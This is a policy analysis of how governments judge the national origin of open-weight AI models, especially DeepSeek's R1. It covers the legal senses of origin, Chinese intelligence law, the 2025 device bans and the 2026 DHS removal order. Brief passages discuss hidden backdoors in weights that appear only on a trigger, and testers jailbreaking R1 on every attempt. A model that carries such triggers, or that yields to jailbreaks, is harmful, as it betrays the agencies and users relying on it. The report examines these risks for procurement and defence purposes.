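# National Origin in Government Evaluation and Procurement of Open-Weight AI Models

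## What open weights are and what "origin" can mean

Since early 2025, several governments have kept Chinese artificial-intelligence models off official devices and out of official contracts. The restrictions followed the January 2025 release of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American systems of the time. DeepSeek offered R1 through an app and also published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone could download them and run R1 without DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. A rule about "Chinese AI" therefore has to address both services run by Chinese companies and Chinese-made models run by others.

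Suppose an agency downloads such a file and runs it on its own servers, with no connection to the internet. The staff's prompts do not reach China, and the developer does not know that the agency uses the model and cannot update the copy or switch it off. A procurement officer who goes by the maker will still call the model foreign, while a network engineer who goes by where the data travels may not. Both views are sensible, because "origin" can mean either who made the model or where its data goes.

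### From weights to derivative models

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This probability is written p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts θ, but the weights stay fixed once training ends, and a deployed model does not go on learning from its users (Lin 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the file would take up about 2.8 terabytes.

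With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, users reach θ only through the developer's app or programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer posts θ for download. A fully open-source model also includes its training data and code, but Luong notes that most models called "open" are open-weight only. A buyer of such a model, like the agency in the puzzle, therefore has the result of the training but no record of what went into it.

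Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on machines that the user or a chosen provider controls. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face submits open source blueprint challenging Big Tech* reports that Hugging Face, the main public library for such files, recommended the strictest version in a submission on White House AI policy. It said that running open-weight models in "air-gapped" environments, which are cut off from outside networks, can help manage information risks. The largest models need a lot of hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. In practice, many users will therefore rent the model from a company that hosts other developers' models.

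Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, which replaces the weights θ with θ + Δ for some adjustment Δ. Lin argues that fine-tuning writes new habits into the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral core. The result is called a derivative model. Luong reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on Hugging Face alone.

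In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. The trained model can pick up much of the other's behaviour without containing any of its weights. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller Qwen models and models from Llama, the open-weight family made by the American company Meta.

### Five senses of "origin"

The easiest sense of "origin" to apply is the location of the developer's headquarters, and people who count models tend to use it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) sorts models this way and finds that Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use in 2026 among scientific papers that relied on a single model family. This sense doesn't give a single answer when a model has makers in more than one country. Luong assigns a model to a country if at least one organisation there helped to make it, and then has to leave out 101 models with both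 American and Chinese makers.

Legal jurisdiction concerns which state can give the developer orders. It usually depends on where the developer is headquartered, though it can reach further. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms to assist intelligence services.

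The location of the servers determines where the user's text physically goes. That location can differ from both headquarters and jurisdiction. For example, a Chinese company can rent machines in Frankfurt, and an American provider can run Chinese weights in Virginia.

The source of the weights is both whoever trained them and whoever supplied the particular copy. An agency that downloads a "DeepSeek" file from a stranger's account has a provenance problem that has little to do with China. Provenance is the record of who made a model, what they made it from, and who has changed it since.

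The last meaning of "origin" is ancestry, the models from which a derivative descends. National labels work worst here. Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, has a Chinese base model. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama have American weights but a Chinese developer and a Chinese teacher model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models. Procurement offices would probably not want to treat some Chinese models as partly American, but that follows if learning from another model's answers passes on a nationality.

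In the puzzle, the maker's headquarters, the weights and the model's ancestry are Chinese, but the servers are domestic. Jurisdiction is divided because China can give orders to the maker but not to the agency that runs the copy.

### Four layers and what self-hosting changes

Which of these senses should matter depends on what could go wrong, and different things go wrong in different parts of the system.

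| Layer | Main worry | With self-hosting and no outside connection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted service | User data goes to the developer and comes within its government's reach | Gone |
| Software around the model | Malicious or flawed code | Remains, but the agency can pick and inspect the software |
| Weights | Backdoors | Remains |
| Outputs | Censorship, insecure code | Remains, apart from filters that ran on the developer's servers |

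Self-hosting has its greatest effect at the level of the service, where it ends the flow of data to the developer and the developer's power to change the model overnight or withdraw it. Hosted American models can be withdrawn too. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, including allied governments.

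The software around the model loads the weights, feeds them text and connects them to tools such as a web browser or a database. The weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection themselves, but some file formats can also contain program code that runs when the file loads, and some developers ship custom code with their models. The remedies are ordinary software security measures: a file format that holds only numbers, a well-examined program to run the model, and tight restrictions on network access. Chinese law adds a complication for software whose maintainers are in China. NCSC describes a 2021 rule that requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the authorities and forbids disclosure until the authorities have assessed them, which could give the state time to exploit a flaw before it is made public.

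Weights are harder to inspect than code, because nobody can read trillions of numbers the way a reviewer reads a program. This makes it hard to find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour, put in on purpose, that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Running the model on an air-gapped system limits the damage, because a model with no connection cannot send documents anywhere, but it does not help much if the model writes software that the agency later installs elsewhere.

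Censorship can come from a filter on the developer's servers or from the weights themselves, and self-hosting removes only the filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which the reluctance of DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "censorship leakage" for what happens when a company builds a product on DeepSeek's weights and its customers unknowingly inherit the restrictions. It is harder to show that Beijing's rules cause this behaviour. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refuse more often when a request concerns China, but cautions that a model's origin combines the effects of regulation with those of training data, architecture and the developer's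 own choices.

Some American firms want the law to follow this division. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, proposed that models may face stricter rules in government systems if a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction developed them, controls them or operates them remotely. It proposed that hosting or fine-tuning public weights domestically should not trigger those rules unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe the letter, endorse the distinction. In the puzzle, a Chinese company developed the model but the agency hosts it domestically, so the answer depends on whether any of those ties continue. The signatories have an interest in the outcome. In a survey that the letter reports, nearly half of the responding companies from the start-up investor Y Combinator ran most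 of their production work on open-weight models.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that sensitive systems cannot rely on companies whose staff, security practices and finances nobody has vetted to the standard of classified work. It holds that AI companies should not be exempt from a rule that applies to every other supplier of strategic technology. Self-hosting does not resolve this concern. The argument is strongest for the weights themselves, since a buyer who cannot inspect them has to trust their maker.

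### What Chinese law can require of a developer

The legal worry begins with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 provides that "any organization or citizen shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Tanner notes that the law does not define "intelligence" or explicitly allow anyone to refuse. Under Article 28, obstruction can lead to up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime (National People's Congress, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017).

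Two further laws cover networks and data. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and security agencies, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies obtain data for national security or criminal investigations, and companies that refuse face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The Cybersecurity Law covers networks within mainland China, whereas the intelligence law applies to organisations and citizens and authorises intelligence work abroad. Moving a Chinese company's servers to Frankfurt would therefore weaken the case under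 the Cybersecurity Law but not under the intelligence law.

Chinese defenders of these laws dispute the alarm. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) mentions one of them, the legal scholar Gu Bin, who made the argument in the *Financial Times*. The laws do set limits. Intelligence work must follow the law and respect human rights, data requests need strict approval, and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers from installing malicious programs. It is doubtful how far these limits would protect a company that refused a request, since it has no right to refuse. The exact wording may also matter less than both sides suppose, since the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the 2017 law as partly codifying what agencies already did.

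These powers are a serious objection to a developer-hosted service, because the company holds users' data and the state can ask for it. When users host their own copy of the model, the company has no such data to hand over. A state agency could still ask a developer to alter a model before release. The phrase "technical support and assistance" is broad enough that a lawyer could not rule this out, but its breadth is not evidence that anyone has used the power on a model.

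### Rules on what Chinese models may produce

For political content, by contrast, the legal duty is explicit. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before public release and content consistent with "core socialist values", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them. A national standard in effect since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the detailed requirements. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides an English text.

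The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content. Assessors sample a model's answers, and at least 90% must contain none of these risks. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer cannot pass by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fail. It has to train the model itself to comply, and it may well publish the same weights abroad. The standard applies to services for the public in China, so it does not require a company to censor an export version, but making a separate version costs money.

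DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company are among the organisations that drafted the standard. According to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), the standards stem from the leadership's fear of output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and firms racing to release new models probably won't follow all of them. Chinese regulators evidently worry about backdoors too, since the standard tells developers to inspect their models for them regularly.

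### The Kaspersky and Huawei precedents

American agencies have excluded foreign suppliers before. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find and remove software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, partly because Russian law lets intelligence agencies compel a company's help. In 2018 Congress barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Both measures covered products that rely on their makers for updates and maintenance, and that an administrator can find and remove. Unlike a router, a file of weights is not a physical device with a serial number, and anyone can copy it, compress it, merge it with another model and sell it under a new name. A digital fingerprint will identify an exact copy, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint while leaving most of the model's behaviour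 unchanged.

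## The 2025 bans on DeepSeek on government devices

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek explained*, and within a week its app was the most downloaded on American iPhones. On 24 January the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", at work or privately, citing the model's "origin" among its reasons. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking the service on 28 January, after staff had used it on government devices for about two days. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that NASA, the House of Representatives and Texas followed by the end of the month, and New York and Virginia by 11 February. Australia's federal government banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February, and iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek* reports that nearly all states and territories soon did the same.

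### Privacy orders and device bans

Early news reports often listed Italy alongside Australia and Texas, but Italy's ban was nationwide and applied to ordinary residents, as TweakTown's *Australian government bans DeepSeek due to national security risks* notes. Italy's data protection authority, which was dissatisfied with DeepSeek's answers about how it handled Italians' personal data, issued the ban on 30 January. An order like this binds the company but has little bearing on somebody who downloads the weights.

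A device ban applies to the government's own staff and leaves the public free to use the app. Australia's ban does not cover government-owned corporations such as Australia Post, according to HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans*. Taiwan, which later tested Chinese apps itself, also barred government use. South Korea's restrictions also affected the public. Several ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in early February, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there from mid-February to late April at the privacy regulator's urging.

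The two measures require different amounts of evidence. A privacy regulator has to find something wrong with how a company treats personal data, whereas a government can restrict software on its own phones as a precaution, much as any other employer can. The New South Wales customer service department described its block as "consistent with the approach taken for many new and emerging applications", a description that does not allege wrongdoing.

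### What three of the texts cover

Virginia's Executive Order 46, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), is the most detailed of the bans. Governor Glenn Youngkin signed it on 11 February and gave staff one day to delete the software. State employees may not download or use the DeepSeek application, or any other from the same company, on government-issued devices. Contractors may not do so on state-owned or state-leased equipment, and nobody may do so over the state's wireless networks. Youngkin also told the state's IT agency to restrict access to the company's websites.

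The order mentions neither weights nor the programming interface. Its instruction to "remove, delete, and uninstall" suggests that Youngkin had phones and laptops in mind, though one could argue that a file of weights is an "application developed by" DeepSeek. Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) describes the order as a ban on using the model through the website or the app. A contractor that runs R1 on its own servers and sells the results to a state agency seems to fall outside the order.

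Youngkin gave four reasons. Code in the DeepSeek application could send login details to China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telecommunications company. The iPhone app could send data without encryption. The security firm Wiz had found an exposed DeepSeek database with over a million lines of sensitive information, including chat histories. Cisco's testers had jailbroken the model on every attempt, getting it to comply with requests it is meant to refuse. Only the last reason concerns the model itself rather than DeepSeek's software and servers. A copy on the state's own machines would be just as easy to jailbreak, but the order does not clearly cover such a copy.

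Australia's Direction 001-2025 requires federal departments and agencies to keep DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" off their systems and to delete any they find, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. "Web services" would normally include the programming interface, and "products" could include the model weights. But Stephanie Foster, the department's secretary, gave only data-related reasons for the ban, citing DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the "exposure of that data to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, which quotes her, reports that only agencies with national security or regulatory functions can seek an exemption, whereas the 2023 ban on TikTok allowed one for any legitimate business reason.

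Two states addressed model weights directly. The South Australian Government (2025) copied the federal wording almost exactly and added a definition. The ban covers everything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", but exempts an open-source language model if its entire codebase is open to inspection, the model runs locally on a government system and the agency has taken appropriate precautions. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* contains the same exemption.

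The exemption is sensible, but its test is odd because inspecting the "entire codebase", which makes sense for ordinary software, reveals very little about how a model's weights will behave. DeepSeek also didn't release R1's training data, so a strict auditor could refuse the exemption to the model that prompted it. The requirement to run the model locally is easier to apply, but it would also exclude an agency that rents R1 from Microsoft's cloud. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, noted in testimony to Congress that developers could already get R1 there.

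The third text, the U.S. Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), never became law. Senators Rosen, Husted and Ricketts introduced it as S.765 on 27 February. It would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write rules requiring agencies to remove any "covered application", which means the DeepSeek application "or any successor application or service" from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. It would have allowed exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers, provided that agencies documented how they would limit the risks. The definition leaves it unclear whether a product counts if Microsoft hosts the weights, because High Flyer's company developed the model but does not provide the service. The bill gives no reasons for the ban. Representative LaHood, a sponsor of the House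 version, said that it would "ban the app from federal workers' phones", according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*.

| Text | App | Website | Programming interface | Downloaded weights | Reasons in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Executive Order 46 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Data leaks, China Mobile code, exposed database, jailbreaks |
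| Australia, Direction 001-2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a "web service" | Unclear; two states exempt some local copies | Data collection, foreign government's access |
| US Senate, S.765 | Yes | Probably | Probably, as a "service" | Unclear | None |

Some American agencies meant their bans to cover the weights. The Navy told its members to refrain from "downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model", which seems to cover more than the app. The Department of Energy was more explicit. Ewart and Nomura (2025), in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, told University of Idaho staff that the department now prohibited DeepSeek's models, including downloadable "open weights" ones, on all its devices.

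### What the tests of the app and website found

The most detailed technical evidence came from NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security testing for mobile apps. In its report, the company urges organisations to test every new version of every app and invites them to get in touch, so it had an obvious interest in alarming findings. But it also explains how it got its results. NowSecure ran DeepSeek's app on real iPhones, recorded the traffic and traced the app's calls to the phone's encryption functions.

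Apple's operating system normally stops apps from sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections. DeepSeek had turned this protection off for its entire app. When a user first opened the app, it contacted a device-profiling server without encryption, and NowSecure could read the phone's language setting, its operating system and an identifier for the installation. A second request sent considerably more data, some of it encrypted. Anyone who controlled a network along the way could have read or changed the unencrypted data.

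This is careless, but less serious than the report's summary suggests. The summary warns that "sensitive data" travels unencrypted and lists prompts among the things at risk, but the unencrypted examples are registration and device data, and the addresses NowSecure lists for the chat itself use encrypted connections. Other flaws were harder to exploit. The app protected some stored data with an outdated cipher whose key was written into its code. It also left a username and password in a cache on the phone, which an attacker could recover under certain conditions, notably if they had the unlocked phone.

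NowSecure also found that the app sent tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The tracking data that NowSecure saw the app handle included the device's name, which on an iPhone often contains the owner's name. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States on an American telecommunications company's network, so an agency that checked only the server's location would not have found a link to China.

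NowSecure concedes that many apps collect such data, but argues that the data becomes revealing when combined. In an example it calls contrived, a user asks which elements people use as nanoparticles. The question looks like a student's homework when it comes from one device, but could mark the user as a target for espionage if it comes from a new iPad on the network that serves American emergency services.

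Feroot Security, a Canadian web security company, deciphered a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to China Mobile's identity-checking systems. The US communications regulator had refused China Mobile permission to operate in the country in 2019. Two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, confirmed the links at the Associated Press's request. But Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, reports that none of the researchers saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. Reardon thought the code probably ran only for some users or some ways of logging in. That would fit a login option for China Mobile's customers, though nobody established this. Feroot's chief executive found it "hard to believe that something like this was accidental", but the code could be deliberate without being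 meant for spying on Americans.

Politicians left out some of these qualifications. The Associated Press had said that the researchers examined only the web version, but Youngkin's order cites the report for a claim about the DeepSeek "application", which the order bans from phones. Representative Gottheimer, the other sponsor of the House bill, spoke of "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. The published tests had shown poor security, Chinese recipients and a possible route to a state-owned company, but not theft.

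The best evidence against the service was in DeepSeek's own terms and privacy policy and required no testing. *Australian government bans DeepSeek* (Pace, 2025), a law firm's commentary, reviews both documents. DeepSeek said it collected IP addresses, device identifiers and users' typing rhythms, stored this data in China and could share it with public authorities. Its terms placed disputes under Chinese law. These policies, together with the powers Chinese law gives the intelligence agencies, are enough to justify keeping official documents out of the app, even if DeepSeek had encrypted everything perfectly.

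### How far the evidence reaches

An agency that runs R1 on its own servers does not use DeepSeek's app, login page or accounts, so the problems with the unencrypted registration data, the ByteDance trackers, the China Mobile script and the exposed database do not apply. NowSecure reached the same conclusion and suggested that users who wanted to keep using the model host it themselves or use a version hosted by a company like Microsoft. It noted that the built-in censorship would remain.

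Of the four layers, nearly all the evidence behind the early bans concerned the developer-hosted service and the software around it. The main exception is the jailbreak result, which concerns the model's behaviour. An agency could test any model for the same weakness, whoever made it.

Anton van den Hengel, a professor at the University of Adelaide, told HR Career that Australia had banned the app "because it comes from China, not because of anything particular that it does", and that people would already have found any code "doing unethical things" in the open model. He is right that agencies can run a private copy. His reassurance about hidden code is much weaker, because a backdoor would be in the weights, not the code. Finding nothing in two weeks was also weak evidence of safety.

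Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, called the Australian ban "country agnostic". Justin Bassi, who heads the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, questioned this in an article reproduced as Senator Paterson's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*. He pointed out that the worry rests on Chinese laws that compel companies to share data. Bassi's description fits Foster's stated reasons better, because a concern about legal jurisdiction is a concern about origin. That concern is legitimate for a service that holds its users' data.

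CyberCX, an Australian security company, did extend the concern to the weights. InnovationAus quotes its assessment that DeepSeek, "the models and apps it creates" and its user data were almost certainly subject to Chinese government direction. This may well be true of the company, but it doesn't establish whether anyone had tampered with R1. CyberCX recommended "at least temporarily restricting access", which seems reasonable for a model that was two weeks old. To justify a permanent ban on the weights, the assessment would need further support, either from tests or from an argument that no test could be good enough.

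### Why officials might still want a broad ban

A rule for tens of thousands of employees should probably fit into one sentence, such as "Do not use DeepSeek." If a rule permits R1 from Microsoft but forbids it from DeepSeek's website, employees have to tell apart two chat windows that may look much the same and carry the same name, and one mistake can put a confidential document on a server in China. There is also a case for banning companies instead of individual programs. TxDOT's *Prohibited Technologies* (2026), the Texas transport department's list, points out that developers can release new applications every day, so no list of apps will be complete.

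I.T. departments also have good tools for enforcing this kind of rule. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy (Repealed)* (2025) told agencies to find and remove the app with device-management software and to block the web services with internet filters. TAMUS Cyber Operations' *Updated Prohibited Tech Guidance* (2025) announced that the Texas A&M University System would block the prohibited companies' domains.

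These tools work on apps and web addresses, so they will not detect a copy of R1 that an IT team has downloaded from Hugging Face or that a supplier has built into a product with a different name. Extending the ban to weights therefore makes it much harder to enforce, even though ease of enforcement was supposed to justify it. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking problem for the later federal ban.

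The argument about staff confusion also has limits, because a full-size R1 would be installed on an agency's servers by specialists, who can follow a rule with conditions. The small distilled versions that fit on a laptop are a harder case, but an agency can forbid unapproved installations of any model. South Australia and Victoria have different rules for the two groups. Staff must not use DeepSeek, but an IT department may run a local copy if it meets the conditions. This arrangement keeps nearly all the benefits of a broad ban.

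When a ban doesn't specify what it covers, the people who apply it have to guess. TAMUS Cyber Operations warned in February 2025 that the state had not clarified whether the Texas ban included the open-source model. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* lists the banned item as "DeepSeek (app)".

### Which bans remain, and which have grown

S.765 has not moved past committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 765 (119th) Full Analysis*. Federal civilian agencies had no common ban until July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security issued one that it made public in October, as *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports.

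Virginia's order runs until a governor amends or rescinds it, and Global Trade Alert's *Ban on DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence for government devices and networks* (2025) lists it as in force. Australia's direction remains on the Home Affairs list. In October 2025 the department added a more general Deny List of products that agencies must remove, which it can extend without writing a new direction for each company. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reports that agencies had until the end of that month to comply. Queensland had adopted a general policy much earlier, replacing its DeepSeek policy within weeks with one for all restricted applications.

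Texas has widened its ban the most. The original ban, announced in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025), applied to state devices and to personal devices used for work. Governor Greg Abbott added six names to the state's list, and DeepSeek was the only AI developer among them. On 26 January 2026 he added 26 more companies and organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan, which brought the total to 50 Chinese firms according to Caixin Global's *Texas Doubles Down on China Tech Ban, Adding AI and E-Commerce Giants* (2026). Abbott's announcement refers to a threat assessment by the state's cyber command but gives no findings about any model. The list also includes the clothing retailer Shein and the television maker TCL, which suggests that the AI developers were listed mainly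 because they are Chinese.

The Texas transport department applies the list to each developer's "entire catalogs of products", including those of subsidiaries and affiliates. Read literally, this bars the department from using the weights of Qwen, Kimi and R1, even on a machine with no internet connection. But the department's more detailed list of forbidden applications covers only browser, mobile and desktop versions. It includes Kimi and DeepSeek's assistant, and its entries under Alibaba include shopping and payment apps but not Qwen. Neither list makes clear whether the ban applies when an American company retrains Qwen and sells the result under its own brand.

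## The Homeland Security order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

Unlike the Texas lists, the federal order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek mentions products that other companies build on its work. The order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", and its scope depends heavily on what that phrase means. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued the order in July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). His department published it on 20 October in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

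### How a FASCSA order comes about

The measures against Kaspersky and Huawei were written for particular suppliers. The 2018 act created a standing procedure that officials can use against any supplier of information technology. It also set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, chaired by a White House budget official, with members from Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the government's central purchasing agency.

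Any member or other federal body can refer a supplier to the Council, which can also act on credible information from outside government. When the Council reviews the risk, it weighs factors listed in its regulations, including the product's access to data, the setting in which people use it, the security of its supply chain and the supplier's ties to a foreign government. Origin is therefore one factor among several. The act defines supply chain risk as the risk that somebody could sabotage a product, add an unwanted function to it or extract data through it, so the Council does not have to show that anybody has done so.

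If the Council recommends an order, it has to summarise the risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures would not work. The supplier gets a confidential notice and 30 days to object. The recommendation then goes to the official responsible for the systems concerned. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and systems that hold "sensitive compartmented information" (intelligence with especially tight access rules). The official can sign an exclusion order to stop purchases, a removal order to make agencies remove what they already have, or both.

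Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the official must review the order at least once a year. The supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court can strike down an order that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record, but the government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

In 2025, the Director of National Intelligence issued the first FASCSA order, which concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. That order applied to intelligence work. The DeepSeek order affects many more offices because it applies to civilian federal agencies.

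### What the order requires

*DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the order at length, identifies it as Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 and gives its original release date as 24 July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) instead dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. Either way, the public learned of the ban months after it was issued.

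Civilian agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, which includes taking them off approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those companies' products from their systems, along with third-party products built on "DeepSeek implementations". Both instructions took effect immediately. For open weights, the removal instruction matters more than the procurement ban because an agency can download R1 without buying anything.

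In Bot Mutiny's account, the third-party phrase applies only to the removal instruction. Read literally, this wording would let an agency buy a product built on DeepSeek's model but require the agency to remove it immediately. Mullin presumably did not intend this, and a sensible purchasing officer would apply the phrase to purchases as well.

The order excludes national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence. The act assigns those systems to the other two officials, so their exclusion does not imply that the department considers DeepSeek safe there. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems in a December 2025 law. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises a provision of this kind, which bars "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service".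 That wording closely follows the Senate bill of February 2025 and is just as unclear about whether it covers model weights. As written, the order may therefore impose a broader ban on civilian agencies than that provision imposes on intelligence agencies.

An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had to apply in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function. It also had to describe any other measures to limit the risk. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) approves or rejects the requests. Johnson reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, which does not match the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes.

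The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis from a site that AI models run, counts the 60-day window for exception requests from 24 July. On that count, the window closed on 22 September, 27 days before the department filed the notice for publication. Agencies presumably received the order in July and had time to request exceptions. But a software company that first read in October that the order might cover its product probably learned too late for its customers to request one.

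Mullin also encouraged agencies to monitor network traffic, tighten controls on data leaving their systems and flag unusual activity until they had finished removing DeepSeek. Like the web filters used for the 2025 bans, these measures help with the app but not with a copy of R1 on an agency's own server.

### The reasons and the evidence for them

Most of Mullin's reasons concern the service that DeepSeek runs, and only one concerns the models.

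| Stated reason | Layer | Evidence | Applies to a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Developer-hosted service | DeepSeek's own privacy policy | No |
| Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' systems | Developer-hosted service | The published laws | Not to the user's data |
| Accounts collect personal data and may track users | Developer-hosted service | Privacy policy, app tests | No |
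| The iOS app has critical vulnerabilities | Software around the model | NowSecure's tests | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Weights and the files that hold them | No test of a model | Yes |

The case against the service is strong, and DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which the order cites, supports it. Mullin wrote that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China. He could have been less cautious, since the only uncertainty is what employees type. He also predicted, reasonably, that the data "could produce actionable intelligence" on its own or combined with public information.

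Johnson points out that some of these concerns could apply to American models too. Any hosted chatbot receives its users' prompts, and many services collect personal data. DeepSeek differs because the Chinese government can demand that data.

NowSecure did find flaws in DeepSeek's iOS app, but it tested the app almost a year and a half before Mullin's order. A new test could have shown whether the flaws were still there.

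Mullin's claim that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" is much weaker. It describes a possibility that nobody could rule out for any large model. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the only research the order cites for it is a study of the iOS app. A flaw in how a phone app encrypts its traffic is not evidence of what is in the weights.

"Malware" is also an awkward word because it normally means harmful program code, not a backdoor in the weights. An agency can keep such code out by choosing a file format that holds only numbers. "Other security vulnerabilities" could include a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks, which testers can measure. The US standards agency, NIST, had published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, and its parent department has a seat on the Council, but The Stochastic Parrot found neither evaluation in the footnotes.

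The public text may not contain all the evidence. The notice refers to the Council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", some of which could be classified, so the government may have evidence about the weights that it did not publish. The public text documents a case against the service but offers little more than a suspicion about the models.

### Four products under the order's wording

In software, an implementation is a working version of a design. A "DeepSeek implementation" might therefore be a running copy of one of the company's models, code that the company wrote, or even another laboratory's model that follows DeepSeek's published design. "Developed using" can mean that a product contains a DeepSeek model or only that its developers used one along the way. The Stochastic Parrot searched all six pages and found no definition of "implementations" and no mention of "weights".

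The order applies most clearly to the DeepSeek app. Because DeepSeek makes and runs the app, agencies may neither buy nor keep it, and all the data-related reasons for the order apply.

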